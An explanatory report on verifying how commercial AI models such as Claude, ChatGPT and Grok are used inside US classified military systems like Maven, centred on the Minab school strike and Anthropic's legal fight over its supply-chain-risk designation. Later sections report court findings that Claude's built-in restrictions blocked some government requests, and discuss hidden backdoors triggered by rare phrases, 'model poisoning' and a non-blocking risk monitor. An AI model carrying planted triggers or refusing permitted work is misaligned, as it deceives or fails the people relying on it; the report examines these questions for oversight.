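# Verifying how commercial AI models are used inside classified military networks

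## What there is to verify, and who wants to know

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI train large AI models and sell access to them, mostly to businesses and private users. Since late 2024 the US military has also run such models on classified networks, which carry secret government information and are separate from the public internet. The models usually work inside another company's software. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir sells to the military for combining intelligence data and planning strikes. Verification here means giving people who do not run the system good reason to believe a claim about it, such as that a certain model is present or that nobody uses it for a forbidden purpose. The US Department of Defense, whose deployments have the fullest public record, now also calls itself the Department of War. Michigan Public's *President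 Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) describes the change as a rebranding. "The Pentagon" refers to the department under either name.

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Twelve days later, US House members Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026) and many of their colleagues wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, asking whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a human had then verified it.

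Asking whether a given model helped choose a given target involves four separate questions, and a truthful answer to one can leave the others open.

### Identity, configuration, use and role

*Identity* means which model runs. The lawmakers named Maven, which is not a model but a system that contained Anthropic's model, Claude, at the time of the strike. By October 2026, Palantir's chief technology officer was listing models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with Nvidia's Nemotron, and saying that users who build applications pick the model themselves (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Two analysts at neighboring desks could therefore be getting their answers from different models. A full answer has to identify the exact weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that let whoever holds a copy run it. The name "Claude" may cover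 several sets of weights, because Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company provides custom models to national security customers (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

*Configuration* is the setup around the model: its standing instructions, the databases it can search, the other programs it can operate, and the safeguards that remain switched on. A letter from 25 senators, published in July 2026, cited press reports about the history of a site in Minab (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). An analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but the note was entered in a tool that was not connected to the authoritative targeting database. If asked what was at the site, a model that could search only that database would probably have described a naval facility, while the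 same model with access to both the database and the tool might have found the school. This example is hypothetical, since the senators did not mention Claude or any other model, but it shows why a verifier needs to know the configuration as well as the model's name.

*Use* is what people ask the model to do. It is mainly what developers restrict in their usage policies, the contractual lists of what their models may not be used for. Amodei's list of Claude's military applications included intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The same model can summarize a maintenance report and then rank buildings for attack, with no change to its weights or setup. Some uses are hard to classify. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms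 Control, discussed systems that generate long target lists for a human operator to approve. Such a system doesn't meet a strict definition of an autonomous weapon, even though it automates much of the targeting.

*Role* is the part that the model's output played in a decision, and public accounts of the Iran campaign disagree about it. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) instead describes Claude as an add-on that helps synchronize Maven's other modules and does not directly recommend targets. The New York Times (2026) gives an intermediate account, in which Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for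 deadly Iran school strike* cites former military leaders who said the Minab compound had probably been on a target list that the US compiled over decades. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes a later Bloomberg report, which found that military records still labeled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven included it among the sites recommended for attack, and that some staff trusted such recommendations too much.

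These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The site could have come from an old list, Maven could have ranked it, and Claude could have only displayed the result. The figure of 1,000 is the least reliable detail. It matches the number of targets the Pentagon struck in the first 24 hours, so it may well describe the output of the whole system rather than Claude's share.

A model's role in targeting is hard to determine even with good access, because many people take part. Defense One, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes a sequence that begins when a commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A weapons specialist matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and an operations staff issues the orders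 to units. A model's output could enter while the intelligence staff is building the database, and a person could still approve every strike at the end. It would then be true that a human decided, but a verifier would learn little from that about how much the person relied on the model.

Palantir's technology chief said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that with AI one person can do it in four hours. Assuming a 40-hour week, staff time falls from about four hours per strike to about 14 seconds. This does not prove that nobody checked the targets, since other people may have vetted them earlier, but an investigator would have to find out where the checking took place.

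### Who holds the answers

The *developer* is the company that trains the model. The *integrator* builds the model into its own software and sells that software to the military, and the *host* operates the computers that the model runs on. In the first classified deployment of Claude, Anthropic was the developer, Palantir the integrator and Amazon Web Services the host. One company can fill two of these roles, and the military can be its own host.

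Each of these parties knows something different. A developer knows the weights it handed over, but may not know whether they are the ones running today. The integrator handles much of the configuration, and its reach can be wide. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other data systems. The host can see which machines are busy. The users know best what they asked and what they did with the reply.

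Secrecy rules then limit who may combine these pieces of information. The US government classifies information at three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A clearance is the government's finding that it can trust a person with information up to a given level, but the person must also need the particular information for an official task, a condition known as need-to-know. An engineer from the developer might therefore hold a Secret clearance and service a model on a Secret network, but have no right to read what officers at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, typed into it.

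### From one model to several

In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that they would offer Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. McKay reported in *Anthropic, Palantir, and AWS Partner to Bring Claude AI Models* that Claude would run in Palantir's environment at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's security grade for cloud systems that hold information up to Secret. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in July 2025. Despite these contracts, the tools from Google, xAI and OpenAI were still not running on classified networks in February 2026, according to Scientific American.

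In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the company's terms of use. Anthropic wanted to keep prohibiting mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on any lawful use. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that bars it from military work and that it has since fought in court. Hegseth allowed six months to move the work to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal for classified environments, as NPR's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) recounts.

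The missile hit the school in Minab the next day. Claude was still in use then, despite the president's order. On March 17 the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products being used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved by September, and that everything on Maven had moved "months ago". Maven users now had ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. In early October, Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's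 tools, and within a week Palantir's technology chief said the same on television. The replacement very likely happened, since the Pentagon and Palantir, its main integrator, agree on it and neither has an obvious reason to invent it. But these statements don't date the change on Maven more precisely than "months ago", so they can't be used to work out which model was used for a particular strike in, say, May.

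### Five outside parties

An *outside party* is anyone who wants assurance about a deployment but does not run it, which includes the model's developer. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike. He added that the use case did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. That second remark can only be about the kind of use the company permits, because whether events on February 28 fit that description depends on the role he said he did not know. A developer needs to know how its model is used to tell whether a customer is following its policy. It also has an interest in how the model is configured, because a model that performs reliably in one setup may fail in another.

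The Pentagon has reasons to resist verification. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether Claude had played a part, and the question alone caused alarm at the Pentagon, according to Scientific American. Anthropic disputes that it meant to signal disapproval of any operation. A senior official complained that negotiating individual uses with a supplier was unworkable. The complaint has some merit. Commanders don't want a vendor ruling on operations one at a time, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies. But a supplier can ask how its model was used without demanding a veto, and much of the case for verification depends on that distinction.

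Overseers within the same country have a stronger claim to this information, since they pay for the system and write the law it must obey. They include legislators, courts, auditors and inspectors general, the watchdogs who work inside government departments. They mostly ask what role the model played. Jacobs and her colleagues wanted to know whether AI had any part in selecting targets, assessing intelligence or making legal determinations, and at what point a human reviewed its work. They also care which model was used, because a fault in one model calls for a different repair from a fault in the targeting database, and the Pentagon has since changed models. The lawmakers asked for a reply by March 20. In mid-July the 25 senators were still asking for the investigation's findings, which investigators had reportedly submitted in April. According to EconoTimes, the findings were still unpublished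 on October 23.

Allied governments may run the same software, supply intelligence to it, or fight beside forces that rely on it. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in 2025. Israel opened the war on Iran together with the United States. An ally that shares intelligence has reason to ask about configuration, to learn whether its reports feed another country's model. It also has reason to ask about the model's role, because its own law may forbid it to assist some strikes. If it runs its own copy, it will also want to know that the weights are the ones it tested.

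International bodies have a legal interest. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two US cruise missiles had hit the school. It counted 157 dead, fewer than earlier reports, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of directing an attack against a civilian object. Investigators can examine missile debris and craters through satellite images, photographs and testimony, but they have no access to comparable evidence of an exchange with a language model on a classified network. Yet individual guilt depends partly on what the attack's planners knew, which may include the model's output.

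Finally, the public includes voters, journalists, researchers and the families of the dead. They need a reliable account of which tasks the military gives to AI and whether people check the results, preferably from someone other than the Pentagon. A list of weights or database connections is of little use to them. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered the Minab strike in March, Hegseth's office referred questions about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment while the investigation was pending. Seven months later, David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, but the inquiry was still unpublished, so there was no official finding to check his view against.

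## How a commercial model reaches a classified network

If the Pentagon ever publishes an account of AI's part in the Minab strike, it will have to draw on records from several organizations. Some of those records predate the war, because many parties handle a model between its training and its use by a military officer. The fullest public description of how a model reaches military systems is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in one of Anthropic's lawsuits over its designation as a supply-chain risk. Most of the details come from statements that Anthropic submitted. They are probably accurate, since the government had a strong motive to dispute them and did not, but they describe only Claude. Vincent reports that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ from one Pentagon workspace to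 another, so ChatGPT and xAI's Grok may have arrived by a somewhat different route.

### Handing over and testing the weights

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025. Anthropic explained in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case, that the ordinary commercial Claude may refuse to work with classified material and that it trained Claude Gov to handle such material better. In 2025 the commercial model also refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

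Anthropic hands the finished model either to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main government contract. After that, Anthropic's only role in the deployment is to answer questions. It presumably keeps a copy of the weights, the results of its own tests and a record of what it delivered and when. The copy of the weights could be useful later for comparison with a running model.

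Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test each new Claude model before anyone may use it in operations. According to the district court, they check its security and evaluate its behavior. Testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with human answers and baseline results. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations and only responds to feedback and requests. The cloud company and the Pentagon therefore hold the test results and decide on approval, and Anthropic sees what they choose to share.

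The tests are good evidence that a particular model could do certain tasks at a certain date. They are weaker evidence about hidden faults, because testers can only sample a model's behavior, and a fault may appear only with unusual inputs. Under Secretary Emil Michael raised this worry in the March 2026 memo that justified the designation, describing Claude as a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The judge observed that the government had not discussed in its record its ability to test each model, or why such testing would fail to find these problems. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. That concession helped Anthropic in court, but it means that any risk that testing misses also applies to the models that replace Claude.

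Undisputed evidence shows that a deployed Claude model cannot change on its own, and that Anthropic cannot patch it the way a company patches ordinary software. To change the weights, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one completely, and the cloud company and the Pentagon have to test and approve that model in turn. This contradicts Michael's memo, which also warned of "drift", in which a model would degrade as Anthropic fed it new data.

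There should be a short list of Claude versions, each with an approval date. This list would give a verifier much of the evidence needed to establish which model could have been running on a given day. The verifier could learn much less from it about configuration, which someone can change in an afternoon without changing the weights.

### Security grades and installation

A model also needs an approved place to run. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by the most sensitive information they may hold:

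- Impact Level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information.
- Impact Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, such as personnel files or export-controlled drawings.
- Impact Level 5 covers more sensitive information of that kind, and unclassified national security systems.
- Impact Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret.

Top Secret systems fall outside this scale and go through a separate process. Civilian agencies have their own scheme, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), whose top level is High.

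In its brief, Anthropic cited FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5 as authorizations that let it support national security work. As the district court noted, those approvals, from June 2025, are the highest for unclassified information, so they do not show that anyone had cleared Claude for a Secret network. Claude's use there depended on Palantir's environment, which operated at Level 6. Anthropic also holds a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency granted after 18 months of vetting. That clearance lets the company support classified projects but does not certify a model.

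Before a system goes live, a designated official normally has to sign an authorization to operate, accepting whatever security risk remains. The supporting file describes the system's parts, connections and known weaknesses, and both the system's owner and the authorizing office keep it. It is probably the best single record of how the system was configured when it was approved. But security assessors mainly check whether an intruder could steal or corrupt the data, so a system could meet every security requirement and still give an analyst a badly wrong answer about a building.

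The host then installs the model. Because a classified network has no link to the public internet, someone has to bring the weights in through a controlled transfer, which ought to leave a log entry. After that, the host's machines probably record which model files they load, when they load them, and how hard the processors are working. This, too, is an inference from how data centers normally operate.

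In some newer deployments, the customer hosts the model. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a June 2026 offer that lets US agencies run Nvidia's Nemotron models on their own isolated computers. Nemotron is an open model, so anyone may download its weights. Agencies can train it further on their own data, and they own the result, including the new weights. This arrangement appeals to security officers because no supplier needs access to the system. But it also removes an outside party that could help verify which model is in use. With Claude, a company outside the government had a copy of the approved weights. Once an agency has retrained Nemotron, Nvidia has only the original, and the agency may hold the only copy of the model in use.

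### Maven and the platform beneath it

At this stage the model can answer questions but has no information about the war. The integrator, which is Palantir in the best-documented deployments, connects the model to data and tools.

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to soldiers. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over. The project's main software is the Maven Smart System, although the Pentagon also uses the name "Maven" for other work, such as programs that recognize objects in images. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a function. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington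 think tank CSIS, cites a report of more than 20,000 users in May 2025. It also gives a rough estimate of 80,000 users at the time of writing, based on Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

The system shows intelligence from many sources on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 in 2024, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson cited by CSIS. Computer-vision models, which are separate from language models such as Claude, search satellite and drone images and mark possible targets with yellow boxes. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects one of these targets, compares the aircraft or weapons that could strike it by distance, time and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same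 software.

Language models come in through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). Its Maven tools include Threads, for working with documents that a user uploads; Agent Studio, which provides assistants with access to an organization's information and tools; and Logic, which lets people who cannot program build functions that call a language model. These descriptions come from unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed, so they show what Palantir offers rather than how officers use it. In commercial versions of AIP, customers choose a model from a catalog. On the Pentagon's classified networks, Claude was reportedly still the only frontier model (one of the most capable available) when Anthropic filed its complaint in March 2026.

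Toh and Mullins (2026) report in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the military, even though taxpayers funded its development. They argue that because the military mostly rents this technology, it has limited capacity to control and oversee the models and data pipelines it depends on. Their argument is more persuasive for the software than for the models. The Pentagon tests models before approving them, at least in Claude's case, but it may have to rely on Palantir to explain exactly how Maven assembled a particular answer.

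Responsibility inside the Pentagon has also shifted. From 2022 the Chief Digital and AI Office, or CDAO, paid for Maven's licenses and managed its text functions, while the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the computer-vision models. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that the CDAO take over all oversight of the Maven Smart System within 30 days. The CDAO's official biography *Colonel Melissa Solsbury* lists the system's program director under Research and Engineering, the branch Michael heads. An inspector who wants records from the opening weeks of the Iran war may therefore have to ask two agencies as well as Palantir.

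### Following one request

Suppose an analyst at Central Command logs in to Maven on a Secret network, opens an assistant and asks it to summarize a month of vehicle movements at a walled compound and suggest what to examine next. The analyst and the request are invented, but they resemble a 2023 Palantir demonstration in which an analyst questions an assistant about the battlefield, receives proposed courses of action and passes parts of a plan along.

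AIP would probably combine the analyst's request with standing instructions and reports from Maven's databases, then send everything to a language model. The model might trigger a search of recent vehicle detections before replying. The analyst would read the summary, check some of the images and perhaps add the compound to a list of possible targets. The table lists the records this might leave.

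| Record | What it could show | Probable holder | Public knowledge or inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Who used Maven, and when | The military or the host | Inference |
| Full request | The analyst's words, and the instructions and reports that AIP added | Palantir's software on the military network | Inference |
| Model call | Which model and version answered | Palantir's software and the host | Inference |
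| Risk score | The score that a safeguard gave the prompt | The military, the host or Palantir | Public for Claude Gov, except for the holder |
| Reply | What the model told the analyst | Palantir's software | Inference |
| Image check | Whether a person confirmed the AI's labels | Maven | Public that users can do this; inference that Maven saves each check |
| Target entry or strike order | What people did next | Maven and the operations staff | Public that users can order strikes in Maven; inference that the order links back to the request |
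| Processor load | That a model was running at that moment | The host | Inference |

The risk score is the only record that is directly documented. The district court found that Claude Gov had a limited safeguard that recorded a score for each prompt but could not block anything, and that Anthropic could not access the scores. The scores might help an inspector find unusual requests among millions, but they don't show what the analyst asked. The finding also doesn't cover the OpenAI and xAI models that Maven users have now.

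US security rules require audit logs on national security systems, so a record of the login almost certainly exists. It is less certain that the full text of requests and replies does. Palantir has a practical reason to keep that text, since engineers need examples to fix a faulty assistant, but storage limits or secrecy could lead the military to delete it after a few weeks. An obvious question for the Minab investigators is whether anyone preserved the text from February 28.

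Even a perfect log could leave the model's role unclear. If an analyst read the model's summary and typed a conclusion into the target list the next morning, Maven would hold two entries with nothing to connect them. The analyst could also have repeated the summary aloud at a meeting. An investigator would need to interview people as well as read the files.

### What the integrator changes

A developer that supplies its model through an integrator may have no contract with the military unit that uses it. If it sold directly to the armed forces, it would at least know its customer. The companies whose platforms carried Claude agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, and in his memo Michael referred to the terms in the "existing contract with our Prime contractor". Anthropic's own 2025 agreement was with the CDAO, a Pentagon office, and not with the officers who plan strikes. When an Anthropic executive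 wanted to know about Claude's part in the Maduro operation, the executive asked Palantir.

Users can also reach several models through the same interface. Michael told reporters that Maven users found Grok much faster than ChatGPT or Claude, and that each had different strengths depending on the mission. Because the users who build applications choose the models, the model used by a tool made with Logic can change without other users knowing. For example, an officer could build a function that drafts a daily summary using one model, and a colleague could later switch it to another without changing how the button looks on the screen.

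Other companies' software adds another layer. CSIS describes a Palantir blog post from March 2026 in which an outside AI system detected objects, Maven took in the detections, and an AIP assistant then answered questions about them. If the outside system mistook a school bus for a military truck, the language model could summarize the detections faithfully and still tell the analyst there was a truck at the site. An investigator who examined only the language model would find nothing wrong with it.

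AI can also help write the software itself. The district court found that some defense contractors have supplied the government with products they created using Anthropic's technology. CSIS raises the possibility that programmers have used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write code for Maven, although neither the government nor its suppliers have said so. If programmers have done this, the code could keep running in Maven long after the model is removed.

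### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon's move away from Claude is the best available test of how much outsiders can learn about a change of model. On March 5, 2026, its chief information officer turned Hegseth's six-month limit into a 180-day deadline, which fell on September 1, for removing Anthropic's products from all the department's systems and networks.

The work was difficult because no competing model was in place. Michael said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not simply turn on other models, since each had to be integrated into classified systems. On June 8, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across its classified systems. Michael gave reporters his estimate of about 90% on September 10, nine days after the deadline, and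 said the rest would follow by the end of the month.

Michael said only that Maven switched "months ago", but these dates help narrow that down. If the Pentagon was still testing replacements in early June, Maven most likely switched in June or July, though it could have switched earlier while tests continued elsewhere. The 90% figure is harder to use because Michael didn't say what it measured. It could be a share of computer systems, users, contracts or requests, and the remaining 10% might be minor office tools or one system that nobody knew how to convert.

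Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, confirmed the replacement on October 11 and said it had no operational impact, according to Stan. But Palantir sells the ability to switch between models, and Sankar added that this ability was driving the company's commercial growth, so his claim that the replacement had no impact deserves more caution than his confirmation of it. His list of current models, which included Google's and Nvidia's, covered the department as a whole. For Maven itself, Michael named only ChatGPT and Grok.

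Two weeks after Sankar's remarks, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude, and that media reports showed it struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. The reports they linked to about the removal date from March, so they are weak evidence against statements from September and October. Toh and Mullins have better grounds for doubting the replacement's adequacy, since a model can be completely removed even if its successor does the job worse. Michael said that users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", but that is an official's summary of opinions, and a published comparison on the same military tasks would be much more convincing.

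The evidence that Maven no longer runs Claude is stronger than the evidence for the broader claim that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic. The district court cited news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. The agency may have stopped since then, or officials may not have been counting it when they spoke of replacing Claude.

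In August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims but accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. Anthropic had also challenged a second designation, made under a different law, in the federal appeals court in Washington. That court rejected the challenge on September 25, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The case was still open in November.

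Better proof of the replacement probably exists in records held by the Pentagon, Palantir and the host. Maven's settings should show which models users can select, the approval files should show when each new model passed its tests, and the host's logs should show when the Claude files were last loaded and whether anyone deleted them. Deletion matters because removing a model from a menu leaves its weights on the disk, and an administrator could start the model again.

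## What the developer can see once its model is deployed

Anthropic has no way to find out whether an old copy of Claude is still on a Pentagon disk. The best evidence of how little a developer sees after delivery comes from two lawsuits the company filed on March 9, 2026, one in the California district court and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a war, so the company had to explain what it could do to a model the military had deployed, and its answers also describe what it can see.

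### Claude Gov after delivery

Most of the technical facts come from a court declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated them as undisputed in her order of August 27. Anthropic cannot view the prompts that military users send to Claude or directly see how they use the model. Once a model is deployed, the company also cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it.

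Anthropic's safeguards on the commercial version of Claude can detect activity that the company considers harmful as it happens, and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only the monitor, which records risk scores on the military's side and can't block anything. Anthropic can't read those scores, so it wouldn't have seen a burst of high ones on the first day of the Iran war. The order doesn't explain what counts as risky, so outsiders can't tell whether the monitor would flag the two uses that Anthropic forbids, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

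These facts come from Anthropic's own witnesses, but the government's lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of the Pentagon's testing in their own argument, and wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". That makes it unlikely that Anthropic has a view into the network that the Pentagon knows about but has not disclosed.

Anthropic gets some information from its customers. The Pentagon sends feedback during testing, and customers tell the company when they are pleased or when something goes wrong. Ramasamy said that outside the dispute over terms, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. But all of this depends on somebody choosing to tell the company, and an officer who uses Claude for a forbidden purpose and likes the result has no reason to report it.

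### The Pentagon's fear of sabotage

The government's case against Anthropic rests on a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Emil Michael signed on March 2, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude, or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation, if the company felt someone had crossed its red lines. He also accused Anthropic of insisting on terms stricter than the law, taking the argument to the press, questioning the use of Claude in an operation, and demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

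Michael later explained that last charge by saying that, at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the red lines. That understandably alarmed a military official, since an officer in a crisis might have to wait for the company to answer. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. The proposal also shows how much the company depended on the Pentagon for information, because it would have learned of a planned exception only when an official called to ask for one.

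In a declaration dated March 17, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". A week later, Michael filed another declaration in which he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, the government was calling the threat "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and political judgments into a future version before handing it over.

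Lin took these changes as one sign that the official reasons were a pretext. She may well be right about the motive, but the later worry is technically much more plausible than the earlier one, and it would be reasonable to have about any supplier. The confusion arose partly because people used "kill switch" for several different powers. Anthropic can't remotely stop a deployed Claude, but it can train a model before delivery to refuse certain requests, and it can decline to supply the next version.

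According to the appeals court's opinion of September 25, built-in restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. The court notes that Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and that it trains the model to follow a written constitution of broader principles. This seems to contradict Lin's finding that the usage policy is purely contractual and that Anthropic can't enforce it by technical means.

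Some forbidden requests are much easier to recognize than others. The wording of a request for a nerve-agent recipe gives it away, but a request to match a list of names to addresses looks the same whether the user is investigating five suspects or working through an entire city in batches. A model that labels a vehicle in a photograph may have no information about whether a person or a program will act on the label. Training can therefore make Claude refuse some dangerous tasks, but it can't reliably enforce a ban on mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, because whether a request violates the ban depends on what happens outside the conversation.

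### The model as a black box

When the D.C. Circuit heard the case on May 19, two of the three judges concentrated on what the Pentagon can't see. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas saying Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

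Katsas and Rao were right about the technology. Nobody can yet determine everything a model will do from its weights, even with a full copy, and a large test can still miss a rare fault. If a fault appears in one of every 100,000 requests, a test with 10,000 prompts would miss it about nine times in ten, but the fault would appear about once a day in a system that handled 100,000 requests a day. A deliberately planted fault would be even harder to find, because whoever planted it could make it appear only in response to a phrase that no tester would think to type.

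The government produced little evidence for this argument in California. The Pentagon had begun auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, but it did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing. This is somewhat reassuring about the Claude models then in use, though an audit can miss a well-hidden fault.

The black-box argument is also a weak reason to exclude one particular supplier, given the government's concession about other companies' models. Lin added that many ordinary software vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update. The only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was the government's claim that it could no longer trust the company.

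Anthropic knows how it trained Claude but can't see what the military does with it. The Pentagon can find out how its people use Claude, but it has to take Anthropic's word for much of what happened in training. More tests would help the Pentagon with that problem, but they wouldn't show Anthropic how the military uses Claude.

### Why two courts reached different results

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth used two laws, and decisions under one of them can be challenged only in the D.C. Circuit. That law, section 4713 of Title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The other, section 3252 of Title 10, dates from a 2010 effort to protect military systems from tampering. Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a live account of a July hearing before Lin, calls the designation under section 3252 unprecedented.

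The two definitions of a supply-chain risk look alike, but the differences in wording decided much of the outcome.

| | Section 3252, Northern California | Section 4713, D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
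| Does motive matter? | Yes: the law targets covert, hostile acts | No, according to the majority |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November 2026 | Designation set aside | Exclusion in force, rehearing request pending |

Lin read section 3252 as a law against hidden attacks. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them in months of polite emails, so she saw no basis for suspecting that it would commit sabotage. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The law required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, and the record contained no discussion of any.

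Beyond section 3252, she ruled that President Trump's order, Hegseth's public post and the formal designation together punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She also ruled that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond beforehand. Some of her strongest evidence was an email that Michael sent Amodei on March 4, the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal. That message is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that the company might sabotage American forces.

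The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it declined to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against courts managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

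Katsas wrote the September ruling for himself and Rao. In the passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions but held that they were irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". When the company denied having a kill switch, he replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior through the training of each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on models that "remain trapped in amber". He did not find that a kill switch existed. His reply is fair but limited. A frozen model is safe from its developer's later decisions, but once it becomes outdated, the customer has to trust the developer again.

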